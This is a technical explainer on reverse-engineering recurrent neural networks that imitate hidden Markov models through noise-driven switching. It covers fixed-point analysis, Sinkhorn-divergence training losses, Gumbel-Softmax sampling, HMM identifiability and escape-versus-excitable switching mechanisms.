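# Reverse-engineering recurrent neural networks whose outputs are random and discrete

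## Recurrent networks, hidden Markov models and sources of randomness

A recurrent neural network (RNN) updates an internal state at each time step from its previous state and the current input, then computes its output from the updated state. Engineers have used RNNs to generate text, music and handwriting, and neuroscientists use them to model how populations of neurons compute. Some of these uses require random output. For example, a mouse left to itself switches unpredictably between grooming, walking and resting, but the bouts have typical lengths and some follow others more often than they would by chance. A network that imitates this behaviour has to reproduce both the randomness and these patterns.

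Reverse-engineering a trained RNN means working out from its weights and activity how it produces its output. Researchers developed the usual methods on networks that give one correct answer per trial. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete attempt so far to explain networks whose outputs are random and discrete.

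### The network and its output

The simplest kind of RNN, often called "vanilla", obeys the rule

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state, a vector holding the activity of every unit at step $t$, and $x_t$ is the input. The matrix $W$ contains the weights between units, and $U$ contains the weights from the input. The function $f$ acts on each unit separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. "State" is a technical term here, which *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) defines as the variables that, together with the present input, determine a system's future without reference to its full past. So $h_t$ must contain everything an RNN retains of its history.

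A second matrix turns the hidden state into one score per symbol, $y_t = A h_t$. These unnormalised scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{y_k}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}.$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one symbol's logit is about 4.6 higher than another's, the first symbol is favored by odds of 99 to 1. Softmax never yields an exact zero, so a network can make a symbol very rare but cannot rule it out. Finally, the program samples one symbol according to these probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, explains that current language models finish each step in the same way.

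### A two-state hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a random process with unseen discrete states, the latent states. The process switches between them with fixed probabilities, and in each of them it emits symbols with fixed probabilities. Two matrices specify it completely. Entry $T_{ij}$ of the transition matrix is the probability of moving from latent state $i$ to latent state $j$, and entry $E_{ik}$ of the emission matrix is the probability of emitting symbol $k$ in latent state $i$. The simplest HMM that Torre and colleagues gave their networks to imitate makes a convenient running example:

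$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05\\0.05&0.95\end{pmatrix},\qquad E=\begin{pmatrix}0.99&0.01&0\\0&0.01&0.99\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its output is a long run of 1s, then a long run of 3s, then 1s again, with a stray 2 about once in a hundred steps. The dwell time is the number of steps between switches. A dwell of $n$ steps has probability $0.95^{n-1}\times 0.05$, which gives a mean of 20 steps, a median of 14 and a standard deviation almost as large as the mean. The chance of leaving a latent state doesn't depend on how long the process has been there, so after fifty steps the chance of leaving at the next step is still 5%.

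The latent states of this example are barely hidden. Only the first can emit a 1, so anyone who reads a 1 knows the latent state for certain, and can predict another 1 with probability 0.9405, a 3 with probability 0.0495 and a 2 with probability 0.01. Earlier symbols matter only after a 2, which both latent states emit equally often. (The probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to the latent states form the belief state, which matters more in HMMs with more ambiguous symbols.)

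RNNs and HMMs both compress the past into a state. *Sequential Neural Models with Stochastic Layers* (2016) explains that an RNN computes this state deterministically from the previous state and the input, while an HMM treats it as a random variable. An RNN that imitates an HMM therefore needs a source of randomness outside its state update.

### Where the randomness can enter

The most familiar way to get random, discrete outputs from an RNN is to sample a symbol at the readout and feed it back as input. In *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2013) trained RNNs to predict the next character or word of a text, using the negative log probability of the true continuation as the loss. He then generated text by drawing a symbol from the predicted distribution, supplying it as the next input and repeating. The network itself is deterministic, so all the randomness in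 the sequences comes from the draws. An RNN that reads the symbols so far and outputs probabilities for the next one is called a next-symbol predictor. The running example is easy for such a predictor. After a 1 or a 3, it gives the same symbol a probability of about 94%, and it needs its memory only to remember which symbol came before an occasional 2. If a 3 is drawn during a run of 1s, the draw itself causes the switch, and the hidden state registers the switch when the 3 is fed back as input.

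Now remove the feedback and supply no other random input. The hidden state $h_t$ then depends only on the initial state $h_0$ and on inputs that are the same every time, so the logits follow an identical course in every run. The draws at different steps are independent, and the probability of a whole sequence is a plain product:

$$P(o_1,\dots,o_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(o_t).$$

In a product of this form the symbols are independent, so a run of 1s cannot make the next 1 more likely. Suppose the network matches the long-run frequencies of the example exactly, with probabilities (0.495, 0.01, 0.495) at every step. Neighbouring symbols then agree 49% of the time, compared with 93% in the HMM, and a run of 1s lasts two steps on average instead of about seventeen. The network could produce long runs by favouring 1 for twenty steps and then 3 for twenty steps, but the switches would come at the same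 steps every time. Choosing $h_0$ at random would shift the switching times, but the later switches would still be predictable unless the dynamics greatly amplify small differences. To make the switches random without feedback, the hidden state itself has to move at random between a condition that favours 1 and a condition that favours 3. Sampling at the readout can add only independent variation, such as the stray 2s.

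Noise injected into the hidden state meets this requirement. In the networks of Torre and colleagues, $x_t$ is a fresh vector of independent Gaussian random numbers at every step, and the sampled symbol is never fed back into the network. An RNN that receives only noise and must turn it into a structured random sequence is a noise-driven generator. Its randomness has two sources, the Gaussian input, which has to cause the switching, and the draw at the readout, which determines which symbol appears. The input weights $U$ give the noise a covariance of $UU^{\top}$ when it reaches the units, so training can make some directions of the hidden state much noisier than others.

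Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, study the continuous-time counterpart. They write the network as a stochastic differential equation,

$$d\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{F}(\mathbf{u})\,dt + B\,d\mathbf{w},$$

in which $\mathbf{F}$ is the drift that the weights produce and the matrix $B$ distributes the noise $d\mathbf{w}$ over the units. By fitting the weights and $B$ they make the activity follow a chosen noisy process inside a low-dimensional subspace. They built one class of network that moves between attracting states when an input tilts the landscape, and another that cycles through attracting states in a set order without any such input. This establishes that an RNN can hold noisy switching. It leaves open what training on output sequences would find, because they fitted the drift and the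 noise directly to a target they had already written down.

*A Recurrent Latent Variable Model for Sequential Data* (Chung, Kastner and colleagues, 2015) gives a different reason for making the hidden state random. It argues that when all variability enters through the output, the network has to convert very small differences in one sample into large differences in its state. The paper's model adds a random vector at each step, with a mean and variance that depend on the previous hidden state. On one corpus of recorded speech, the average log-likelihood rose from 7,413 for the best standard RNN to at least 9,223, though the gain on handwriting was slight. The argument matters for real-valued signals, where the output distribution has to take some restrictive form. With three symbols, softmax can approximate any distribution over the next symbol arbitrarily closely, so a next-symbol predictor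 with enough memory can in principle match any three-symbol process.

Chaos is the remaining source, and it needs no noise at all. Chaudhuri and Handebagh (2024), in *Harnessing and modulating chaos to sample from neural generative models*, start from a classic network with random weights and a gain $g$ that scales them all:

$$\tau\,\frac{d\mathbf{h}}{dt} = -\mathbf{h} + g\,W\tanh(\mathbf{h}).$$

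When the gain $g$ is below 1, activity dies away to zero. Above 1, a large network becomes chaotic, and trajectories that start close together separate exponentially. In one demonstration with 250 units, shifting each unit's starting value by at most 0.0001 produced a trajectory that soon became uncorrelated with the original. Chaotic activity also replaced the usual random numbers in an image generator, which produced pictures of faces. Raising the gain made the pictures change faster without retraining. A second design is closer to an HMM. It adds random weights to weights that store patterns as stable states, so one network both holds the states and supplies the variability.

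*Deterministic networks for probabilistic computing* (2017) uses one deterministic recurrent network as the noise source for another. Correlated noise can badly distort the second network's samples, but inhibitory feedback in the first network reduces the correlations.

On a computer, noise and chaos are more alike than they seem. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a sampled output is a deterministic function of its inputs once the weights, the context, the decoding procedure, the numerical environment and the state of the pseudo-random number generator are fixed. The same holds for simulated Gaussian noise. The difference is whether the variability comes from the equations under study, as it does in a chaotic network. An explanation of such a network has to account for the source of its randomness as well as its use. With a noise-driven generator, a researcher can turn the external noise off,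 scale it up or replay exactly the same noise in an altered network.

### Fixed points and the standard recipe

A fixed point is a hidden state $h^*$ that the update rule maps to itself under a constant input. If $F$ stands for the whole update, then $h^* = F(h^*, x^*)$. Fixed points are useful because a nonlinear network behaves almost linearly close to them, and linear systems are easy to analyse. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned this into a recipe that is still in common use:

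1. Run the trained network on its task and record the hidden states it visits.
2. From many of those states, search for nearby states where the network barely moves, by minimising the speed $q(h)=\frac{1}{N}\lVert h-F(h,x^*)\rVert^2$, where $N$ is the number of units. The input $x^*$ stays constant, usually at zero.
3. Keep the end points where $q$ is below a small threshold.
4. At each one, compute the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives $\partial F_i/\partial h_j$, and find its eigenvalues.

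Sussillo and Barak worked in continuous time and minimised half the squared velocity. The formula above is the equivalent for networks that move in discrete steps. Running the network until it stops would find only the points that attract it. Minimising $q$ also finds saddles, which attract along most directions and repel along a few, and slow points, where the speed is small but not zero.

The Jacobian $J$ maps a small displacement $\delta$ from the fixed point to $J\delta$ after one step and $J^k\delta$ after $k$ steps. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the displacement changes by a factor of $|\lambda|$ per step. The fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1 and unstable if any has magnitude above 1. Complex eigenvalues add rotation. The time constant $\tau = 1/\bigl|\ln|\lambda|\bigr|$ gives the memory span in steps, which is about 9.5 for an eigenvalue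 of 0.9 and about a thousand for 0.999. For a ReLU network, the Jacobian is $W$ with the rows of the silent units set to zero.

Sussillo and Barak's main demonstration was a network of 1,000 units that had to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three input lines. They found eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of signs, and saddles between them. As they weakened an input pulse step by step, the trajectory passed closer and closer to a saddle, as one would expect if the saddle controls the switch from one memory to another.

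The best-known success on a practical task is *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019), which trained four types of RNN to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. Each type had about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve rather than in separate clumps. At each point, nearly all eigenvalues were well inside the stable range and a few were close to 1. In the main example, trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction held its value for around a thousand words, while the average review had about 175. This arrangement is called a line attractor because the state stays where it is along the line until an input moves it. Words such as "delicious" moved it one way, words such as "horrible" moved it the other, and neutral words hardly moved it, so the networks were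 in effect counting good and bad words. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) builds on the same approach and cites this result.

The method had known limits even there. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) justifies it with the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which guarantees that a nonlinear system and its linear approximation behave alike near a fixed point, provided no eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1. A perfect line attractor violates that condition, although Smith and colleagues note that this has caused little trouble in practice. Accumulating error is a more serious problem. For the sentiment classifiers, the linear approximation was off by about 10% after one step and drifted away from the real network over many steps. Smith and colleagues reduced the error by training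 a network together with a switching linear approximation of it, but they concede that their method is hard to make stochastic.

### Assumptions that random outputs break

A network that imitates the running HMM has no single right answer at any step, unlike a sentiment classifier, which has one for every review. Two independent copies of the HMM emit the same symbol only 49% of the time, so a step-by-step comparison would mark a perfect imitation wrong on about half the steps. Training a noise-driven generator on such a comparison would push it toward the constant output (0.495, 0.01, 0.495), which has the lowest average squared error but contains no switching. Averaging activity over trials also hides the switches, because they fall at different steps each time. Next-symbol predictors avoid the training problem because their loss compares a predicted probability with the symbol that came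 next. A generator reads no symbols, so Torre and colleagues had to compare whole distributions of sequences.

Noise also had a different role in the deterministic tasks, where it was a disturbance that a good solution should withstand. Sussillo and Barak mention it mainly to observe that a noisy system dwells near its attractors and that noise can make a slow point indistinguishable from a true fixed point. A noise-driven generator, however, would never switch if it withstood its noise perfectly. This makes the usual choice of zero input questionable. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had good grounds for that choice, because the average word vector in their data was almost zero and linearising around that average gave the same results. Gaussian noise also averages to zero, but a ReLU unit near its threshold passes positive fluctuations and blocks negative ones, so the noise does not cancel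 out and can move the point around which the network settles.

Finally, the recipe assumes that the network behaves similarly with and without noise. This held for the sentiment classifiers. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues started them from states visited during the task and removed the input, the hidden state almost stopped changing within a few steps, close to where it had started. The generators of Torre and colleagues also settle without input, but always at the same fixed point, and a single fixed point cannot represent two latent states.

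## Training on random sequences and testing the match

Elia Torre, Michele Viscione, Lucas Pompe, Benjamin Grewe and Valerio Mante, of the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich, studied whether and how a network with a continuous hidden state can switch at random between discrete conditions. They presented the work at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They chose HMMs as targets because an HMM is discrete and random by construction, and because neuroscientists already use HMMs to divide natural behaviour into episodes. They eventually hope to derive testable hypotheses about how circuits of neurons produce such behaviour. They first needed a different loss function, because the usual ones would have trained the network not to switch.

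### Why one target per run fails

Suppose a generator turns noise $x$ into outputs $y_t(x)$, and the loss compares each output with the symbol $o_t$ of a training sequence. Write the symbol as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the symbol's place and zeros elsewhere. The noise and the training sequence come from separate random draws, so the expected squared error splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert y_t(x)-o_t\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert y_t(x)-\bar o_t\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert o_t-\bar o_t\rVert^2.$$

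Here $\bar o_t$ is the average target. Only the first term depends on the network, and a constant average output reduces it to zero. In the running example, this constant output has an error of 0.51 per step, while a perfect imitation of the HMM has exactly twice that error, 1.02.

In *Trial matching*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2023) had the same problem with recordings from mice that had learned to lick after feeling a touch on a whisker. The mice sometimes missed, and the model was supposed to miss as often. In an artificial test dataset, one brain area responded on only 80% of trials, but a network fitted only to trial averages gave the same noisy, intermediate response every time. With the real recordings, the average activity of the model's neurons correlated at 0.30 with held-out data whether or not the loss accounted for variability. The two losses differed only when Sourmpis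 and colleagues paired each simulated trial with its best match among the recorded ones. The correlation was then 0.48 with the loss that accounted for variability and 0.28 with the loss that didn't, against a ceiling of 0.52.

### Comparing sets of sequences

The remedy is to compare a set of generated sequences with a set of targets, ignoring the order of the sequences in each set. Suppose the targets are 1111 and 3333, and the network generates 3333 and 1111. Comparing them in the given order gives eight errors, but the best pairing gives none. A network that generated 1111 twice would still have four errors under any pairing, so the loss penalises a lack of variety.

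The best pairing is expensive to find for large sets, and it changes abruptly as the sequences change. Torre and colleagues therefore used a smoothed version in which one generated sequence can be shared out among several targets. Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018), in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*, analyse the smoothed cost, which for finite sets is

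$$\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(\alpha,\beta)=\min_{P}\ \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}C_{ij}+\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{\alpha_i\beta_j}.$$

$C_{ij}$ is the distance between generated sequence $i$ and target $j$, and $P_{ij}$ is the weight that the plan $P$ assigns to that pair. The plan must use up the fixed total weight of every sequence, which is $\alpha_i$ for a generated sequence and $\beta_j$ for a target. The second sum is zero when the plan spreads each sequence evenly over all targets, and it grows as the pairing becomes more definite. The constant $\varepsilon$ sets how much this sum counts. At $\varepsilon=0$ the formula gives the ordinary optimal transport cost, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another.

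Torre and colleagues measure distance by joining the one-hot vectors of a sequence into one long vector. Two sequences that differ at $m$ steps are then $\sqrt{2m}$ apart. If a switch comes three steps late, the distance is about 2.4, while a 100-step sequence that is wrong at every step is about 14 away. The loss is therefore smaller for sequences that nearly match, which helps gradient descent.

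The smoothing has an unwelcome side effect. Because it favours vague pairings, a network can lower $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon$ by making its outputs less varied than the targets. For very large $\varepsilon$ the cheapest solution is a single output repeated. With squared distances that output is the mean of the targets, as *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) explains, and this is the averaging problem over again. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects it by subtracting the cost of comparing each set with itself:

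$$S_\varepsilon(\alpha,\beta)=\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(\alpha,\beta)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(\alpha,\alpha)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(\beta,\beta).$$

If a set has too little variety, comparing it with itself gives a low value, so less is subtracted. Feydy and colleagues proved that, for ordinary distances on a bounded space, $S_\varepsilon$ is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

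That guarantee covers every statistic of the sequences, including their timing, but it holds only for complete distributions. With three possible symbols, there are about $5\times10^{47}$ sequences of length 100, and a training batch contains 4,096. Two batches from the same HMM will differ, so sampling noise can hide a small remaining error in the network's timing.

### Drawing symbols without blocking the gradient

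Gradient descent also needs to know how a small change in the logits would alter the loss. A discrete draw hides this, because a tiny change in a logit usually leaves the drawn symbol as it was. The Gumbel-Softmax method gets round the difficulty in two steps. It first adds to each logit $y_k$ a random number $g_k=-\log(-\log u_k)$, with $u_k$ uniform between 0 and 1. Choosing the symbol with the largest sum gives exactly the softmax probabilities. The method then replaces that choice with a second softmax:

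$$\tilde o_k=\frac{e^{(y_k+g_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(y_j+g_j)/\tau}}.$$

The result is a vector of positive numbers that add up to 1, and it varies smoothly with the logits. It is nearly one-hot at a low temperature $\tau$ and nearly uniform at a high one. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, explain that low temperatures give realistic samples but very noisy gradients, so in practice they start with a high temperature and lower it during training. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lowers the temperature during training, and uses one-hot samples to build the final controller. Torre and colleagues kept $\tau=1$ throughout, as Jang and colleagues did in one of their experiments.

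At that temperature the samples are noticeably soft. If the logits favour one of two symbols by 99 to 1, the average soft value of the favoured symbol is 0.963 instead of 0.99. The HMM's symbols are one-hot, so a network can reduce its loss by making its odds more extreme. To bring the average soft value up to 0.99, it would need odds of about 530 to 1, and real draws would then produce the rarer symbol 0.2% of the time instead of 1%. In the running example, this mainly affects the stray 2s and has little effect on when the network switches. *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) proves that taking the largest entry of a soft sample gives the exact softmax probabilities at any temperature, but notes that the gradients are biased for the discrete problem. A variant from Jang and colleagues uses hard samples in the forward pass and soft ones only for the gradient, which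 would have removed the mismatch with the one-hot targets.

### The easier case of next-symbol prediction

A next-symbol predictor needs none of this. Its usual loss is the cross-entropy,

$$L=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(o_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_{t-1}),$$

the average surprise at each symbol given the ones before it. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence, so this loss takes in all of the temporal structure even though it works one step at a time. For the running HMM the lowest possible value is about 0.25 nats per symbol (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). A noise-driven generator under the same step-by-step loss cannot get below 0.74, because its noise contains no information about the symbols it is supposed to predict.

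The known minimum also lets a researcher measure how far a predictor is from optimal without deciding in advance which statistics matter. *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* compares trained networks with the best possible predictor, and its linear recurrent networks come close to it.

In principle a generator has a likelihood too:

$$P(o_1,\dots,o_T)=\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(o_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\Bigr].$$

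The average is taken over all possible values of the noise, which consists of 10,000 Gaussian numbers for 100 inputs and 100 steps. Nearly all noise samples put the switches in the wrong places for any particular sequence, so simple sampling estimates the average badly. Sourmpis and colleagues tried two solutions to a similar problem. The first, a likelihood computed after pairing the trials, did not by itself recover the two kinds of response in their artificial data. The second was an adversarial loss, in which another network is trained to distinguish generated trials from recorded ones. It worked only when they gave that network summary statistics of each trial and added the loss on trial averages.

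### The networks and their targets

Torre and colleagues trained plain ReLU networks with 50, 150 or 200 units, and drove them with 1, 10, 100 or 200 independent Gaussian inputs. Most of the targets were linear chains, HMMs whose latent states form a row and in which each step leads at most to a neighbour. The state at one end emits mainly 1s, the state at the other end mainly 3s, and those in between emit mixtures. With $M$ latent states the chance of moving to a given neighbour is $q_M=0.05^{1/(M-1)}$, so that the chance of crossing the chain in the fewest possible steps is always 5%. This choice makes the longer chains much quicker to change state:

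| Latent states | Chance of moving to a given neighbour | Mean dwell time, end state | Mean dwell time, inner state | Length of training sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 20 steps | none | 100 |
| 3 | 0.224 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.368 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.473 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 40 |

The five-state chain leaves its inner states at almost every step. Torre and colleagues intended the series to run from clearly discrete to nearly continuous, and it does. Only the two-state chain stays in one latent state for long, so it is the main test of whether a network can wait for a random length of time. Two other targets have more connections. One is a fully connected HMM with three latent states, each of which emits a different symbol most often. The other is a ring of four latent states, in which each state emits its own pair of symbols, one more often than the other, and neighbouring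 states share a symbol.

The four chains, three network sizes and four input dimensions make 48 combinations, and three random seeds for each give 144 networks. Six more networks, all with 150 units and 100 inputs, learned the fully connected and ring-shaped HMMs. Each network trained on 30,000 sequences from its HMM, usually for fewer than 1,000 passes through the data, which took 5 to 20 minutes on one graphics card. Convergence became less reliable as the number of latent states grew, so Torre and colleagues used shorter sequences for the larger HMMs. They kept only the seeds that converged, so their results don't show how often training succeeds.

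In the six networks analysed most closely, the loss fell, plateaued, then fell again. The first drop would be expected if the networks began by learning the average output, although the loss curve alone cannot confirm that. The second drop coincided with the appearance of noise-driven orbits in the hidden state. Validation loss stayed close to training loss, so the networks had not simply memorised their 30,000 examples.

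### Four measures of the match

To test the trained networks, Torre and colleagues compared four properties of their output with those of the target:

- The aligned distance pairs 5,000 generated sequences with 5,000 from the HMM by the smoothed matching described above, and averages the distance between partners. The same calculation on two sets from the HMM supplies a baseline.
- The transition matrix gives the probability that each symbol follows each other symbol. It concerns observed symbols, and is not the matrix $T$ of the latent states.
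- The observation frequencies are the overall proportions of the three symbols.
- The volatility is the proportion of steps at which the symbol changes.

The networks matched their HMMs on all four measures when they had enough inputs. For the linear chains, the aligned distance approached the HMM baseline as the number of inputs rose, and the errors in the transition matrix were almost zero with 100 or more inputs. Network size mattered less, and increasing it beyond 150 units helped little. The fully connected and ring-shaped HMMs gave similarly close matches. Torre and colleagues used 150 units and 100 inputs for the rest of their analysis.

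More inputs probably help because the network can learn to receive separate noise along many directions of the hidden state. One Gaussian number per step already supplies plenty of randomness, but a single input can only push the hidden state back or forth along one fixed direction. With 100 inputs, the network can send different fluctuations to different groups of units.

### Timing that three of the measures cannot detect

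Dwell times in the two-state HMM average 20 steps. With a switching probability of $p=0.05$, their variance is $(1-p)/p^2=380$ and their standard deviation is 19.5, so very short and very long dwells are both common. Torre and colleagues, however, describe the switching in their networks as "quasi-periodic" and compare it to self-induced stochastic resonance, in which noise produces switches at near-regular intervals. If the intervals were near-regular, the network would imitate this HMM poorly, even with exactly the right average dwell time.

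Comparing the HMM with two other processes that have the same emission probabilities and mean dwell time can show which measures detect a difference in the distribution of dwell times. The first process must pass through two stages before it switches, and each stage has a 10% chance of ending at every step. The second switches every 20 steps from a random starting point.

| Process | Standard deviation of dwell time | Dwells of 5 steps or fewer | Neighbouring symbols equal | Symbols 20 steps apart equal |
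|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state HMM | 19.5 | 23% | 93% | 55% |
| Two stages before each switch | 13.4 | 8% | 93% | 45% |
| Switch every 20 steps | 0 | 0% | 93% | 0.01% |

All three processes have exactly the same observation frequencies, volatility and transition matrix, because those measures depend only on pairs of neighbouring symbols, and in each process a switch falls between two neighbours one time in twenty. The transition matrix covers only a single step, although Torre and colleagues describe it as a measure of long-range dynamics. They also show that the rate of switching settles to a steady value during training, but that rate is also an average.

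Only the aligned distance could reveal the difference, because it compares whole sequences. For example, about 0.6% of the HMM's 100-step sequences contain no switch, and a process that switched every 20 steps would produce nothing similar to pair with them. Such exact regularity would probably raise the average distance visibly. The two-stage process would be harder to detect, because most of its sequences can be paired with reasonably similar HMM sequences and the baseline distance is already well above zero. The training loss also compares whole sequences, so it pushes the network towards the right timing, but its sensitivity is limited for the same reasons.

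The published match establishes that the two-state networks switch at the right average rate, but not how irregularly they switch. Either a histogram of dwell times or the agreement between symbols 20 steps apart would settle this, and both are easy to compute from the sequences that Torre and colleagues had already generated.

### Different latent states with the same outputs

Even a perfect match in every output statistic would not show that a network contains the latent states of its target, because HMMs with different latent states can have identical output statistics. For example, one HMM might have a single latent state that emits 1 or 3 with equal probability. Another might have two latent states, one that always emits 1 and one that always emits 3, and move to either with probability one half at each step. Both produce 1s and 3s like flips of a fair coin, but the latent state never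 changes in the first HMM and changes half the time in the second.

The running example has such doubles as well. Split its first latent state into two, give both the old emission probabilities, and use

$$T'=\begin{pmatrix}0.90&0.05&0.05\\0.20&0.75&0.05\\0.03&0.02&0.95\end{pmatrix},\qquad E'=\begin{pmatrix}0.99&0.01&0\\0.99&0.01&0\\0&0.01&0.99\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each half of the split state has a 5% chance of moving to the third state, and the third state has a 5% chance of returning to one half or the other. If the starting probabilities agree, the symbols have the same distribution as before the split. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (Zubia and Jansen, 2026) calls two HMMs output equivalent when they assign the same probability to every finite sequence, and notes that adding or renaming latent states can produce an equivalent of a given HMM. *Hidden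 Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (2013) also notes that a larger HMM can generate the same observations.

Uniqueness therefore depends on what one assumes beforehand. In *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013) proved that if the number of latent states is known, the distribution of three consecutive symbols determines the HMM, apart from the names of its states, provided that the transition matrix is invertible and no state's emission probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'. The two-state chain meets both conditions. The longer chains fail the second because Torre and colleagues built the inner states as mixtures of the two end states. The ring also fails it because, with four states and only three symbols, at least one state's emission probabilities must be a weighted combination of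 the others'. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing them does not settle whether an HMM is unique. Zubia and Jansen showed that an algorithm can always decide this in principle, but that important versions of the problem are coNP-hard, so a fast method for all cases would imply P = NP.

In practice, the outputs may reveal little about the process that generated them, as the three-state chain shows. A two-state HMM that switches with probability 0.112 and has emission probabilities (0.899, 0.010, 0.091) and (0.091, 0.010, 0.899) matches the chain on the frequency of every symbol, pair and triple, up to the rounding of these numbers. The two differ only over stretches of four or more symbols, and then only slightly. For example, 1111 makes up 23.9% of four-symbol stretches in the three-state chain and 23.6% in the two-state HMM. That gap would be hard to see in 5,000 sequences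 of 30 symbols. A network trained on the three-state chain could therefore score perfectly on the frequencies, the volatility and the transition matrix while switching between only two internal conditions.

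## Mechanisms that could produce random switching

A generator that imitates the two-state HMM has to hold its hidden state in one condition for about 20 steps on average and then move it quickly to another. Four mechanisms could do this. The hidden state may sit in one of several stable states until noise pushes it out, noise may set off an excitable cycle, a built-in current may carry the state from one attractor to the next, or a chaotic network may switch without any noise. All four can produce an average of one switch every 20 steps, but they differ in their fixed points, in the spread of their dwell times and in how strongly the switching rate depends on the noise.

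### Noise-driven escape between stable states

The simplest arrangement has one stable fixed point for each latent state. Torre and colleagues describe it as the solution one would expect, a landscape with one well per latent state. In one dimension, the state $y$ behaves like a ball that rolls downhill on a surface of height $V(y)$ while noise of strength $\sigma$ shakes it:

$$dy=-V'(y)\,dt+\sigma\,dw.$$

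The ball spends most of its time near the bottom of a well. Once in a while, a run of pushes in the same direction carries it over the barrier into the next well. If the barrier is $\Delta V$ higher than the bottom, the escape rate is

$$r=C\exp\left(-\frac{2\Delta V}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $C$ depends on the curvature of the surface. DeVille, Vanden-Eijnden and Muratov (2005), in *Two distinct mechanisms of coherence in randomly perturbed dynamical systems*, add that for weak noise the escapes form a Poisson process. The ball moves around its well many times before it escapes, so its position contains no trace of how long it has been there. The chance of leaving therefore stays constant, as it does in an HMM, and the dwell times have the same geometric distribution.

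The fraction $2\Delta V/\sigma^2$ is the barrier-to-noise ratio. Suppose $C$ is 1 per step. A ratio of 6 then gives a switching probability of 0.0025 per step, or one switch in about 400 steps. Halving the ratio to 3 raises the probability by a factor of $e^3$, about twentyfold, to the running example's rate of 0.05. Either halving the barrier or doubling the noise variance would do this. Almost any dwell time is therefore possible, but achieving a particular one requires a precise ratio. At a ratio of 3, a 10% error in the ratio changes the mean dwell time by about 30%. The formula is only approximate at such a low ratio, because its derivation assumes weak noise, and the ball may cross the barrier and immediately fall back.

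### Excitable cycles and self-induced stochastic resonance

An excitable system has a single stable fixed point. Small displacements from it die away, but one beyond a threshold sends the system on a long excursion before it returns. The standard example is a nerve cell that fires and recovers. *Self-induced stochastic resonance in excitable systems* (Muratov, Vanden-Eijnden and E, 2005) showed that small noise can turn such a system into a nearly regular oscillator without periodic input. The effect requires one part of the system to change much faster than another.

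DeVille and colleagues explain it with the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, a two-variable simplification of a nerve cell:

$$\alpha\dot x=x-\tfrac13x^3-y+\sqrt{\alpha}\,\sigma\dot w,\qquad \dot y=x+a.$$

The constant $\alpha$ is small, so $x$ changes quickly and $y$ slowly. For $a$ above 1, the system has one fixed point, which is stable. A cycle runs as follows:

1. While $y$ hardly changes, $x$ sits in one of two wells. For $x$ alone, this is the same landscape as in noise-driven escape.
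2. The slow variable $y$ drifts in a direction that makes the occupied well shallower.
3. The escape rate rises exponentially as the barrier falls. At first an escape would take far longer than the drift, and later it would take far less time. The jump therefore comes close to the point where the two times match, which is where $\Delta V(y)=\tfrac12\sigma^2\ln(1/\alpha)$.
4. After the jump, $x$ is in the other well, which is still deep. Now $y$ drifts the opposite way, and this well becomes shallower in its turn.

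The fixed point lies at the end of one of these drifts, but noise always triggers a jump before the system arrives.

A rising escape rate makes the timing of switches regular. If the chance of a switch starts at 1 in 5,000 per step and doubles every two steps, the dwell times average about 20 steps with a standard deviation of less than 4. The standard deviation for the HMM is 19.5.

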